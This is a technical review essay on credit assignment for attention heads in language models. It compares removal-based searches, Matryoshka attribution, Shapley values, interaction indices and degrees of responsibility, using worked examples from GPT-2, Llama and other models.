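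$$Y(a) - Y(a,\; M \leftarrow a',\; W \leftarrow a)$$

This is the ordinary joint removal effect, except that the heads in $W$ keep their outputs from the clean run. In the earlier example, where a backup writes 1 only when its primary is missing, removing the primary has the full effect of 1 if the backup is held at 0.

Researchers seldom know which heads to pin, so Vaidyanathan and colleagues average over many possible sets of pinned heads, or witnesses. This averaging reverses the ranking of the name movers in GPT-2 small's indirect object identification (IOI) circuit.

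| Group | Ordinary joint removal effect | With witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Primary name movers | 0.14 | 1.16 |
| Backup name movers | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Ordinary removal makes the backup heads look five times as important as the primary heads, but with witnesses, the primary heads have about twice the effect of the backups.

Witnesses don't help with every kind of redundancy. If both rocks hit the bottle at the same moment, the bottle still breaks without Suzy's rock, even when Billy's is held to what it actually did. The ten heads behind reader B are redundant in the same way, so removing one has no effect even when the other nine are pinned.

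Pinning can also hide a real contribution. If the experimenter removes an S-inhibition head but pins every later head, the outputs of the name movers it normally influences don't change. The measured effect then includes only what reaches the model's output directly or through MLPs.

### Learning which sets to remove

Scoring random sets is one way to use this idea. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe a version that compares the average effect of sets containing a head with that of equally large sets without it, which is related to the Shapley value. But every head needs many sets, which takes too long in large models. Their main algorithm, JuntaLearner, learns where to look instead:

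1. Give every head a number, initially 0, that controls how likely the algorithm is to choose it.
2. Draw several sets of $k$ heads by adding random noise to the numbers and taking the $k$ highest.
3. Replace each set's outputs with those from another prompt, pinning some later heads if desired, and measure the damage.
4. Use gradients to raise the numbers of heads that increase the damage and lower those of the others.
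5. Repeat, reducing $k$ in stages once the leading heads stop changing.

The default set sizes for GPT-2 small are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1 heads. Large sets can reveal effects that appear only when several heads are missing, and smaller sets help show which heads in a promising set matter. Choosing whole heads is a yes-or-no decision, which has no gradient, so the algorithm computes gradients from a smooth version of the choice.

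The final numbers don't rank the heads well because the optimiser, Adam, scales each head's updates by the recent size of its gradients. A head with a small but steady effect can therefore end up as high as one with a large effect. JuntaLearner instead ranks heads by adding up the gradients it recorded during training, after rescaling each step to a standard size and limiting how much any one step can count.

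Computation depends on the number of steps, sets and prompts, but not on the number of heads. On the slowest task in Llama-3.1-8B, training took 14 to 16 minutes, compared with 97 minutes for removing every head separately. In the two smaller models tested, GPT-2 small and Qwen3-1.7B, training was 2 to 8 times slower than removing every head separately.

### Does learning sets beat removing single heads?

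Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings on five tasks in each of the three models. The necessity score is the damage from removing the top-ranked heads, as a fraction of the damage from removing all heads. The sufficiency score is the performance that remains when only the top-ranked heads keep their normal outputs. Specificity is the necessity score minus the average damage to other tasks. All three scores give extra weight to small sets of heads and no credit for values above 1.

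| Ranking | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, default settings | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact single removals, signed | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Exact single removals, ignoring sign | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With default settings, JuntaLearner is only about as good as removing heads one at a time. How one ranks heads from the single removals matters more. Ranking them by the size of their effect, whether helpful or harmful, lowers necessity by 0.08 compared with putting the helpful heads first. JuntaLearner's tuned results look better, but each is the best of 24 to 76 configurations, chosen separately for each model, task and score. The default settings are also those that scored best across the same tasks, so even their 0.01 advantage over single removals could be due to selection.

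Single removals measure redundant heads badly but still do well on the necessity score, probably because the score doesn't require finding those heads. In the IOI circuit, S-inhibition heads have large single effects and come before both the primary name movers and most of the backups. Removing them can disrupt both groups even if neither is on the list. Removing the top-ranked heads can therefore be very effective at breaking a behaviour when the ranking leaves out many of the heads that produce it.

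Training on sets seems to help a little. Vaidyanathan and colleagues estimated the effect of each setting with a statistical model of all their training runs. Starting with large sets and shrinking them gave better predicted scores than using single heads throughout, for all three scores in all three models. But each improvement was less than one standard deviation of the estimate, so the result is persuasive only because the improvement was consistent.

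Pinning did not work as well as the IOI example suggested. Pinning every eligible witness lowered all three scores (specificity, necessity and sufficiency) in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B by about 0.6 standard deviations each, which is weak evidence of harm. In Qwen3-1.7B, it improved specificity by 0.7 standard deviations but lowered necessity by 1.8 and sufficiency by 2.5. The default settings for all three models pin nothing. Pinning probably did poorly partly because it also blocks the indirect routes through which heads such as the S-inhibition heads work, while the evaluation lets all later heads respond.

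### Heads to keep and heads to remove

JuntaLearner looks for heads whose removal breaks the behaviour. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, look for components that preserve it when everything else is replaced. Their method also trains a score $s_h$ for each component. At every step it picks a random budget $k$ and calculates

$$\alpha_h = \sigma(s_h + c_k), \qquad \sum_h \alpha_h = k$$

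where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $c_k$ is whatever constant makes the sum come out right. Each component's output is then a mixture: a fraction $\alpha_h$ of what it would normally compute, and the rest from another prompt. The algorithm adjusts the scores to improve the answer. Because the budget keeps changing, one training run produces a ranking that works for circuits of any size, each nested inside the next like Russian dolls.

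A result from Chen and colleagues explains why the two goals lead to different lists. The smallest circuit that preserves a behaviour includes every input to an AND gate but only one input to each OR gate, and the reverse is true of the smallest set whose removal stops the behaviour. In the toy example, any four heads keep reader B at its maximum, but stopping it completely means removing all ten. Reader C needs all ten heads to work, so removing any one stops it. A short list chosen to preserve a behaviour can therefore omit backup heads, and one chosen to stop it can omit heads that only work together with a head already on the list.

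The scores partly reflect this difference. Across the same 15 combinations of model and task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that Matryoshka attribution scored 0.55 on necessity, compared with 0.65 for the default JuntaLearner. The two methods scored almost the same on sufficiency (0.58 and 0.59), but Matryoshka attribution's worst result was better (0.42 against 0.32). Matryoshka attribution had lower specificity, at 0.36, so removing its top-ranked heads did relatively more harm to other tasks.

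Arora and colleagues report that the version of Matryoshka attribution that ranks connections leads the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark's official leaderboard, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The benchmark's main score, CPR, rewards circuits whose logit difference exceeds the full model's. The method's training does too, because it maximises the logit difference without a limit. It therefore rewards leaving out components that oppose the right answer, such as the negative name movers, even though they take part in the computation.

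The ranking reverses under CMD, which penalises such overshoot. Across the benchmark's 12 combinations of model and task, JuntaLearner's CMD averages 0.24 and Matryoshka attribution's averages 0.92, where lower is better. But the Matryoshka circuits recovered the behaviour with fewer components on average, so they still suit someone who wants a small circuit that gives the right answer.

### Why the scores are not shares

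Each of these methods can suggest which heads belong in a group, and most can rank them, but none measures what fraction of the behaviour a head accounts for. In Matryoshka attribution, adding 5 to every head's score leaves the circuits unchanged, because $c_k$ falls by 5 to compensate. A score of 6 therefore doesn't mean twice as much credit as a score of 3, since scores of 11 and 8 would give the same circuits.

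JuntaLearner rescales every step and limits large gradients when computing its scores, which makes the ranking more stable but discards information about how large each effect was. Gate-based search labels each connection by how it combines with others, so it doesn't try to divide the effect.

Conditional co-ablation comes closest to measuring how much a backup contributes, but it squares the logit changes. If two backups had no effect on the logits before the primaries were removed, and one now has twice the effect of the other, its score is four times as large. The scores of several backups also don't add up to their joint effect. Two backups that can replace each other might both score close to 0 even after the primaries are removed, because either can still compensate for the loss of the other. Finding them would require adding one to the primary set and measuring again.

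## What does a Shapley value say about a head?

Unlike the scores from these searches, which rank heads, Shapley values add up to the total effect. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in the early 1950s to divide a group's earnings among its members. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's expected marginal worth to a randomly formed group.

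### Heads as players

In a transformer, the players are the $n$ heads, which form the set $N$. The payoff of a set $S$ is the output score when only the heads in $S$ write normally and the writes of all other heads come from the corrupted prompt. Subtracting the score with every head replaced makes the payoff of the empty set 0:

$$v(S) = Y(a,\; N \setminus S \leftarrow a') - Y(a,\; N \leftarrow a')$$

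The payoff of the full set is the joint removal effect of all the heads. The Shapley value of head $h$ is

$$\varphi_h = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{h\}} \frac{v(S \cup \{h\}) - v(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

The numerator is the effect of adding $h$ to the heads in $S$. The formula averages this effect over all sets of the same size, then over all sizes. We get the same result by adding the heads one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change when $h$ is added. The removal effect is the change when $h$ is added last. The change when $h$ is added first resembles the restoration effect, except that the embeddings still come from the clean prompt.

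In the earlier example, one head writes 1, another writes 2, and a later component squares the sum to get 9. The first head contributes 1 if it is added first and 5 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 3. The second head contributes 4 or 8, so its Shapley value is 6. These values split the leftover 4, which belonged to neither head, equally between them.

*Advances in Value Theory* lists the four standard axioms behind this rule:

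- Efficiency: the values add up to the payoff of the full set.
- Symmetry: interchangeable players get equal values.
- Null player: a player who never changes the payoff gets 0.
- Additivity: if a payoff is the sum of two others, each player's value is the sum of its values for those two.

No other rule satisfies all four. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) proves this using simple payoffs that equal 1 when every member of a given group is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside the group get 0 because they never change the payoff. The members are interchangeable and their values must sum to 1, so each of $k$ members gets $1/k$. Every other payoff is a weighted sum of these, so additivity determines its values too. In the squaring example, the payoff is 1 if the first head is present, plus 4 if the second is present, plus another 4 if both are.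 The heads split that last 4 equally, so the first gets 1 + 2 = 3 and the second gets 4 + 2 = 6.

### What the average recovers and what it hides

Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce an output of 1. Removing just one leaves the output at 1, so both removal effects are 0. But each head is added first in half of the orders, where it raises the output by 1, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. *MeClear* (2026) makes the same argument about two items in an AI agent's memory, either of which is enough to cause the same harm.

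In the ten-head toy model, every head gets 0.1 with all three readers, for different reasons:

- Reader A: each head adds 0.1 wherever it comes in the order.
- Reader B: the first four heads to arrive add 0.25 each, and a given head has a 4 in 10 chance of being one of them.
- Reader C: the last head to arrive adds 1, and a given head has a 1 in 10 chance of being last.

The axioms give this answer without any calculation, since the heads are interchangeable and their values must sum to 1. They give the same answer for the reader that needs at least five heads, where removing or restoring any single head has no effect. The Shapley value therefore recovers credit that single-head experiments miss. But a researcher who knows only that each head has a value of 0.1 can't tell whether removing one would reduce the output by a tenth, eliminate it or leave it unchanged.

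The Shapley value also doesn't distinguish an active primary head from a dormant backup. In the earlier example, where the backup writes only when the primary is missing, the output is 1 if either head is present, so each gets 0.5. But in a normal run, the primary writes the entire output. Direct logit attribution would give the primary 1 and the backup 0, and so would removing each head while holding the other at its normal output.

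Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed groups of heads on the IOI task. The 118 heads outside the circuit had an effect of +1.44 with the circuit intact and −1.08 without it. If we treat these heads as one player and the circuit as another, the heads' Shapley value is the average of the two effects, 0.18, and the circuit's is 3.50. The 118 heads therefore look almost irrelevant, even though they have a large effect in either case.

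### Estimating the values

Researchers usually estimate Shapley values by removing heads from the intact model one at a time, in random order, and crediting each head with the resulting drop in score. They then average each head's credit over many orders. In GPT-2 small, the first order takes 145 runs per prompt. Each later order takes 143, because the runs with all the heads and with none can be reused. Averaging over more orders reduces the error, just as using more prompts does. For the redundant pair, the marginal effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 across orders, so 100 orders give a standard error of 0.05.

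Large effects that occur in few orders are harder to estimate. If a behaviour needed all 144 heads, the first head removed in each order would get all the credit. After 100 sampled orders, at least 44 heads would still have an estimate of 0, though every head's true value is 1/144. The estimates would still add up to exactly the right total, because the steps within each order do, so a correct total is not evidence that the individual values are accurate.

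*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) introduced two shortcuts for image-recognition networks. The players were filters, the units that detect visual patterns. The first shortcut, truncation, abandons an order once the damaged network's performance falls below a threshold, and counts the remaining effects as 0. The second stops sampling filters that are clearly inside or outside the top $k$, and uses the remaining runs on the uncertain ones. Each shortcut reduced the computation by roughly a factor of ten.

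Ghorbani and Zou then ranked the 17,216 filters of the Inception-v3 network. Removing the top 10 lowered its accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) still uses their method of concentrating sampling on uncertain units.

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, adapted these shortcuts to attention heads. They truncated each order once fewer than half the heads remained, to give more weight to networks that are mostly intact. This can bring back the problem that the Shapley value was meant to solve. Reader B's output stays at 1 until fewer than four of its ten heads are left, so every effect sampled before the cutoff is 0. Under Ghorbani and Zou's rule, sampling would continue until the output had collapsed.

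To decide when to stop sampling a head, Held and Yang used a bound on the error after $t$ samples:

$$|\hat\mu - \mu| \le \sigma_t\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(3/\delta)}{t}} + \frac{3R\ln(3/\delta)}{t}$$

Here $\hat\mu$ is the estimate, $\mu$ is the true value, $\sigma_t$ is the observed standard deviation, $R$ is the range of possible samples and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error. With their settings of $R = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the last term is $10.2/t$. Distinguishing a head's value of 0.01 from zero would therefore take more than 1,000 samples, even if every sample were identical. The whole calculation took about 100 times as much computation as gradient-based scores, and several days on one GPU.

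### Pruning harmful heads

Held and Yang wanted to find heads that help with one language but interfere with others. They trained XLM-R, a multilingual model with 144 heads, on English examples to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 15 languages, they estimated the heads' Shapley values from accuracy on 512 examples and removed the heads whose values were clearly negative.

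This removed between four and nine heads per language and raised accuracy in all 15, by an average of 1.59 percentage points. Removing the same number of heads, chosen for their small gradients, raised accuracy by an average of 0.4 points, while removing random heads usually lowered it. One head in layer 6 had a positive value for Swahili and a negative value for the other 14 languages.

On a second task, labelling parts of speech, removing 18 selected heads raised accuracy in Chinese from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 random heads also raised it, to 55.3%, so part of the gain did not depend on which heads were removed.

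These results show that the sign of the value is useful, but they don't show that averaging over orders helps. The gradient scores ignored whether a head helped or hurt, and Held and Yang did not test signed scores from removing one head at a time, which ranked heads much better than unsigned ones in *Slaying the Hydra*. Held and Yang's truncated estimates also produced better pruned models than plain random-order estimates, by 1.6 points on average, even though truncation moves the estimates away from the true Shapley value. This may be because the plain estimates were noisier.

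Fekete and Bjerva (2024), in *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values*, applied the method to 67 English grammatical constructions in two models, BERT and RoBERTa. Removing the top 10 of 144 heads for a construction greatly reduced accuracy, and accuracy kept falling almost linearly as they removed more. When they grouped constructions with similar values across the heads, related constructions often ended up together.

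The grouping depends on the sizes of the values, but the stopping rule establishes only their signs. Sampling of a head stops as soon as the error bound is smaller than the estimate, so when the estimate is 0.02, the true value could be anywhere between 0 and 0.04.

### Values for something other than behaviour

With few players, no sampling is necessary. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, divide a single head's contribution among its query, key and value channels. Each channel can come from either the clean or the corrupted prompt, so there are only eight combinations to run. The query's share is

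$$\varphi_Q = \tfrac13(S_Q - S_\varnothing) + \tfrac16(S_{QK} - S_K) + \tfrac16(S_{QV} - S_V) + \tfrac13(S_{QKV} - S_{KV})$$

where the subscripts of $S$ list the clean channels. On the IOI task, the query accounted for most of the name movers' contribution and the key for most of the S-inhibition heads'.

This split is exact, but the payoff $S$ measures only how closely the head's output aligns with a direction that separates the two candidate answers. It leaves out how later layers respond to that output, so the shares show what determined the output but not how much the output affected the model's answer.

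The payoff is even further from behaviour in Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*. For each head and each of 500 maths problems, Bouchaffra recorded which positions received the most attention. The payoff of a set of heads is the joint entropy of these records, a measure of how much they vary from problem to problem. To save computation, the method ignores interactions among three or more heads:

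$$\phi_i = H_i + \tfrac12 \sum_{j \ne i} I(i;j)$$

$H_i$ is the entropy of head $i$, and $I(i;j)$ is the information that heads $i$ and $j$ share. The plus sign should be a minus sign, because two heads that share information have a joint entropy below the sum of their separate entropies. If two identical heads each have an entropy of 1, their joint entropy is also 1, so each should get 0.5. Bouchaffra's formula gives each 1.5.

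The measurements also reached their maximum. Nearly all pairs of heads in BERT's first layer had shared information of about 6.215, the natural logarithm of 500 and the largest value that 500 examples can produce. Bouchaffra interprets this as high redundancy, but any two heads would get the same score if neither produced the same record twice, even if they did unrelated things.

Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads in GPT-2 raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing random heads raised it to about 38.0. The score may work here because it favours heads whose attention varies. If each of the other 11 heads in a layer shares all of head $i$'s information, the formula reduces to $6.5\,H_i$. With the correct sign, it would be $-4.5\,H_i$, which reverses the ranking. No head's true share of a joint entropy can be negative, so the formula cannot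 safely leave out larger groups of heads when heads overlap this much.

Other recent work applies Shapley values to classifiers that predict whether a language model's answer is right. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) calculates each head's contribution to such a prediction. A head can be a good indicator of a correct answer without helping to produce it. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from a classifier, but then tests whether the heads matter to the language model by zeroing up to 800 of the highest-, lowest- and middle-ranked heads and recording whether the model's own predictions change.

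### Credit for pairs and groups

Harsanyi dividends keep the information about groups that Shapley values lose by averaging. They are the weights on the simple payoffs in the uniqueness proof. A single head's dividend is the payoff of that head alone. A larger group's dividend is calculated in the same way as $J(T)$, but starting from a model with every head missing instead of an intact one. Each group's dividend is split equally among its heads, and a head's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. The table shows the dividends for two heads with a joint payoff of 1.

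| Arrangement | Removal effect of each head | Shapley value of each head | Dividend of each head | Dividend of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Primary and dormant backup | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | −1 |

For two heads, the pair's dividend is $-J$, so a negative dividend indicates redundancy. The second and last rows are identical because dividends depend only on the payoffs. To find out which head is the backup, the researcher still has to look at what each one writes.

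Ten heads already have 1,023 dividends, which is too many to read, so an interaction index is used to summarize them. The Shapley interaction index for a pair is the effect of adding both heads minus the effects of adding each alone, averaged over sets of the other heads with equal weight for each set size. In the toy model, it is 0 for reader A, −0.028 for reader B and +0.111 for reader C, so it distinguishes three cases that have the same Shapley values. But it is also 0 for the reader that needs at least five heads, so it doesn't distinguish that reader from reader A. When three other heads are present, that reader needs both heads in the pair, which makes the interaction positive. When four are present, either head is enough, which makes it negative, and the two effects cancel in the average.

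*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for large interactions without testing every group of inputs. It can handle about 1,000 inputs, up from about 20 for earlier interaction indices. It relies on sparsity, meaning that a few interactions often account for most of a language model's response to missing inputs. It hides carefully chosen sets of words and identifies the groups that matter with an error-correcting code, like those used to recover messages from noisy channels. In the review "Her acting never fails to impress", it finds that "never" and "fails" work together, whereas single-word methods credit each of them with positive sentiment.

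SPEX describes the payoff with Fourier coefficients. The coefficient $F(T)$ is half the difference between the average payoff when an even number of the heads in $T$ are present and the average when an odd number are. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, give formulas for converting these coefficients into other measures. For the Shapley value, the formula is

$$\varphi_h = -2 \sum_{T \ni h,\ |T|\ \text{odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}$$

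The formula includes only groups with an odd number of heads. In the first three rows of the table, each head's own coefficient is −0.25, which gives a Shapley value of 0.5. The pair's coefficient is 0, −0.25 and +0.25, respectively. It is the only number that differs between the three arrangements, but the formula leaves it out.

SPEX needs about 20,000 runs for 100 inputs. ProxySPEX needs about a tenth as many because it assumes that when a group of inputs interacts strongly, its subsets usually do too. It trains a sum of small decision trees to predict the results of random removals, then calculates the Fourier coefficients of this fast stand-in for the model. It can miss an interaction that appears only in a large group and not in its subsets.

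Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX on the heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three layers (96 heads) at a time. They measured accuracy on 120 history questions for 5,000 random sets of heads, which took about 2.5 hours on one GPU. They used the results to choose which heads to keep, and tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. Models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate than those pruned with a purely additive fit to the same data. Interactions between heads in the same layer also accounted for more of the variation in deeper layers.

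Some of those interactions may come from the procedure, because after removing heads, Butler and colleagues scaled up the remaining ones in the same layer to compensate. If a layer has two heads that each write 1, removing one makes the other write 2. Even a linear reader's output then stays the same, so the heads look redundant. The scaling would affect early layers too, so it doesn't by itself explain the increase with depth.

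*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* argues that a few important heads can be found without modelling interactions. It compared its own additive search with ProxySPEX by zeroing the top five heads that each method found for maths problems. The damage was comparable, although the additive search used 300 runs to search all 1,024 heads and ProxySPEX used 500 to search 96. But ProxySPEX had a tenth of the runs that Butler and colleagues used, and the comparison could not show the benefit of finding heads that matter only in combination.

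### One model, many payoffs

The axioms guarantee a unique answer only after the researcher has chosen a payoff. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) show that different ways of setting up the calculation give very different values for the same prediction. They think this makes the usual appeal to uniqueness meaningless. For heads, the choices include what replaces a removed write. A constant write can have a large value under zero ablation, but its value is always 0 under mean ablation.

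A head's Shapley value also depends on the scale used to measure the output. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared values for a model's probability, its log odds and its final decision, and found that even which input ranked as most important could change. Suppose two candidate tokens start out tied, one head adds 1 to the logit difference and another adds 5. The first head gets 17% of the credit for the logit difference and 24% for the probability. It gets 50% for the decision, because either head alone is enough to break the tie.

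Shapley values computed from different payoffs can reasonably be treated as answers to different questions, so the axioms can't be used to defend one set of values over another. A researcher only has to say which question they are asking, and any ablation requires the same choices.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the axioms themselves don't match what people want from an explanation. But additivity has at least one good justification. If the score is an average over prompts, Ghorbani and Zou's reading of the axiom guarantees that a head's value is the average of its values on the individual prompts. Few researchers would want to give that up, but the axiom also forces every dividend to be split equally.

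### Networks with half their heads missing

A head's Shapley value averages the effect of removing that head, giving equal weight to each possible number of other missing heads. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so the effect of removing a head from the otherwise intact model counts for 1/144 of its value. Cases with fewer than ten other heads missing count for 7%, and those with at least 72 missing count for half. Much of the value therefore depends on damaged networks that never process text in ordinary use.

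*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) raises a similar objection to Shapley values for a model's inputs. In the original theory, any group of players may form, but some sets of inputs should not count when explaining a model. Including them can give credit to irrelevant inputs and none to relevant ones.

Held and Yang's truncation is one response, though it can hide redundancy, as it does with reader B. Another is to change which orders of adding heads count. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) drops the symmetry axiom so that researchers can use what they know about cause and effect. If the primary head is always added before its backup, the primary gets a credit of 1 and the backup gets 0. That matches a normal run, but the researcher must already know which head is the primary.

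Heavily damaged networks are also the right ones to study for pruning many of a model's heads. Held and Yang's Shapley values had their largest advantage over gradient scores, 12.2 percentage points of accuracy, when only 44% of the heads remained.

### Splitting a head in two

The values also depend on what counts as one player. Suppose again that either of two heads is enough, so each gets 1/2. If two smaller heads replace the second head and each is still enough on its own, all three heads are interchangeable and get 1/3 each. The first head's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although neither what it writes nor the model's output has changed.

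Merging players has similar effects. If the two players are head 9.9 and the rest of the model, including the embeddings, the head's Shapley value on the IOI task is 1.43, the average of its removal and restoration effects. Splitting the rest of the model into separate heads and MLPs would generally give head 9.9 a different value.

Splitting the writes further can produce a stable answer. Suppose the heads write 1 and 2 along the same direction and the reader responds only to the sum. If a researcher cuts both writes into equal tiny pieces, the pieces are interchangeable, so the first head gets 1/3 of the credit and the second gets 2/3. The straight path gave the same shares earlier, and Sundararajan and Najmi describe integrated gradients as an extension of the Shapley value to continuous quantities. But these shares depend only on the sizes of the writes, so they are the same whether the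 reader is linear, saturating or all-or-nothing.

A more practical reply is that heads are natural units, because each has its own attention pattern and nobody splits them arbitrarily. Training can still produce several heads that do the same job. Suppose copying a repeated token requires one head to record the previous token and another to copy the answer, so each gets 1/2 of the credit. If the model also has a spare previous-token head, the copying head's share rises to 2/3 and the two previous-token heads get 1/6 each. The increase makes sense if credit measures how hard a head is to replace, since only the copying head has no substitute. If credit measures what a head does in a normal run, the copying head should still get 1/2.

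## When is there no correct credit for each head?

No experiment can settle whether the copying head deserves 1/2 or 2/3 of the credit, because each figure is correct under a different definition of credit. A researcher has to choose which definition to use. People often confuse this problem with two others. Credit can be hard to measure, as when a head's share is real but very small. More data helps only with this problem. The head can also be the wrong unit, because the model's computation is divided in some other way. Then even a precise question about one head may have an uninformative answer.

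### Effects with more than one sufficient cause

Most experiments on heads rely on an idea that the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973, that an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without the cause. Mueller (2024) argues in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that this test misses causes when an effect is overdetermined, meaning that it has several causes and each is enough alone. For example, if Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle and both rocks hit it at the same moment, the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so the test counts neither throw as a cause.

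Mueller argues that removing components one at a time can miss redundant ones, even though effects in a neural network come in degrees. When two components feed a third that is near its maximum output, each has only a small effect on its own, and researchers usually apply a cutoff that turns the measurements into a list of components that are in or out. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, single removals will systematically miss those kinds.

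In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet found simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The known cases were backup heads, which are more like a second cause that takes effect only if the first fails, and the effects of components that act together usually add up. Later evidence comes closer to overdetermination of this kind. In Wang's copying experiment, removing head 4.11 and 24 other heads together did far more damage than the two separate removals combined, but this could also happen if heads change what they write once head 4.11 is missing. In research on step-by-step reasoning, several pathways write the answer at the same time, one drawing on the question, another on the worked examples and another on the model's own reasoning. Makou and colleagues cite this research and treat the pathways as interchangeable, which would make the answer overdetermined.

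### Degrees of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, propose a number for such cases. A cause's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that must change before the effect depends on this cause. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters have to switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6–5, each vote for the winner is already decisive and has a responsibility of 1.

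For the ten heads behind reader B, let the effect be that the output is at its full value of 1. Removing a head doesn't change this until six others have been removed, which leaves the state at exactly 4. So $k$ is 6 and the head's responsibility is 1/7.

| Measure | Value for one head behind reader B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | How far does the output fall if only this head is missing? |
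| Restoration effect | 0.25 | How much does the head achieve alone? |
| Shapley value | 0.1 | How much does it add on average, over all orders of adding the heads? |
| Responsibility | 1/7 | How close is the model to a state in which this head is decisive? |

Someone who wants to delete one head needs its removal effect, while responsibility is the measure for finding out how much damage the model can withstand. Chockler and Halpern suggest responsibility as a measure of fault tolerance. Here, a responsibility of 1/7 means that the output stays at its maximum after the model loses any six heads.

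The ten heads' responsibilities sum to 10/7, so they are not shares. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later account of the same measure, points out that responsibilities don't behave like probabilities. It also considers letting responsibility fall as $1/2^k$, which in some cases seems closer to people's intuitions. Each head would then get 1/64 instead of 1/7, so the exact number is partly a convention.

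A head's responsibility also depends on how the researcher describes the effect. If the effect is that reader B's output exceeds 0.5, seven other heads must be silenced before a given head becomes decisive, so its responsibility is 1/8. It falls to 1/10 if the effect is that the output isn't 0. All these figures hold only if each head must be either intact or silent. If the researcher may set another head's write to −5, that single change brings the state down to 4, and the responsibility for full output rises to 1/2.

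Chockler and Halpern discuss the same difficulty when Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her responsibility is 1 if we may suppose that Billy throws accurately and still misses, and 1/2 if we may not. Likewise, a primary head with a dormant backup has responsibility 1 if the experimenter may hold the backup's write at 0, and 1/2 otherwise.

A head's responsibility can also vary between prompts. When a page has all ten signs of French, the ten heads that each detect a different sign each have a responsibility of 1/7 for full output. When a page has only four of the signs, each active head has a responsibility of 1. A head that is active on both pages has an average responsibility of 4/7, which differs from its responsibility on either page.

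The effect of interest can be an intermediate state instead of the model's output. Mueller illustrates this with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the hiker would also have survived without the boulder. Similarly, a head can be essential to an intermediate state but not to the answer.

Mueller found an example in Pythia-70M. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists included a feature (a learned direction in an attention layer's output) that responds to successions such as "1, 2, 3", but nothing that fed into that feature. Mueller repeated the search using this feature's activation as the score instead of the model's output. The new circuit contained features that detect particular numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. These features help explain how the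 model recognises a succession, but the earlier search had missed some of them.

### More than one circuit that works

Even the question of which heads are sufficient can have many answers, such as the 210 sets of four heads that each keep reader B at full output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) looked for this kind of ambiguity in multilayer perceptrons that had learned Boolean functions, which combine true-or-false inputs. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. In every case, several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour. A single circuit could also have several interpretations.

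*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a transformer can have more than one circuit for the same behaviour. A circuit here is a sparse set of connections that preserves the behaviour to within a chosen tolerance when all other connections are set to a fixed value, usually zero. More sets qualify under a looser tolerance, so the number of valid circuits depends partly on which tolerance the researcher chooses.

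The different circuits for Makou and colleagues' copying task were mostly interchangeable, but circuits aren't always. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on variants of the same task can share few connections and work poorly on each other's variants. It concludes that a model may use different mechanisms for examples that researchers group under one label.

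Testing each circuit on the other's prompts can distinguish these situations. If both circuits work on both sets of prompts, the choice between them is arbitrary, and so is the credit of a head that appears in only one. If each circuit works only on its own prompts, the head may have a definite role on one set and none on the other, in which case it was a mistake to look for a single credit that covers both.

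### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some published theorems that seem to rule out correct credit altogether concern a model's input features and make specific assumptions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study methods that are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the total effect, and linear, which is essentially Shapley's additivity axiom. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any moderately rich class of models, such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves.

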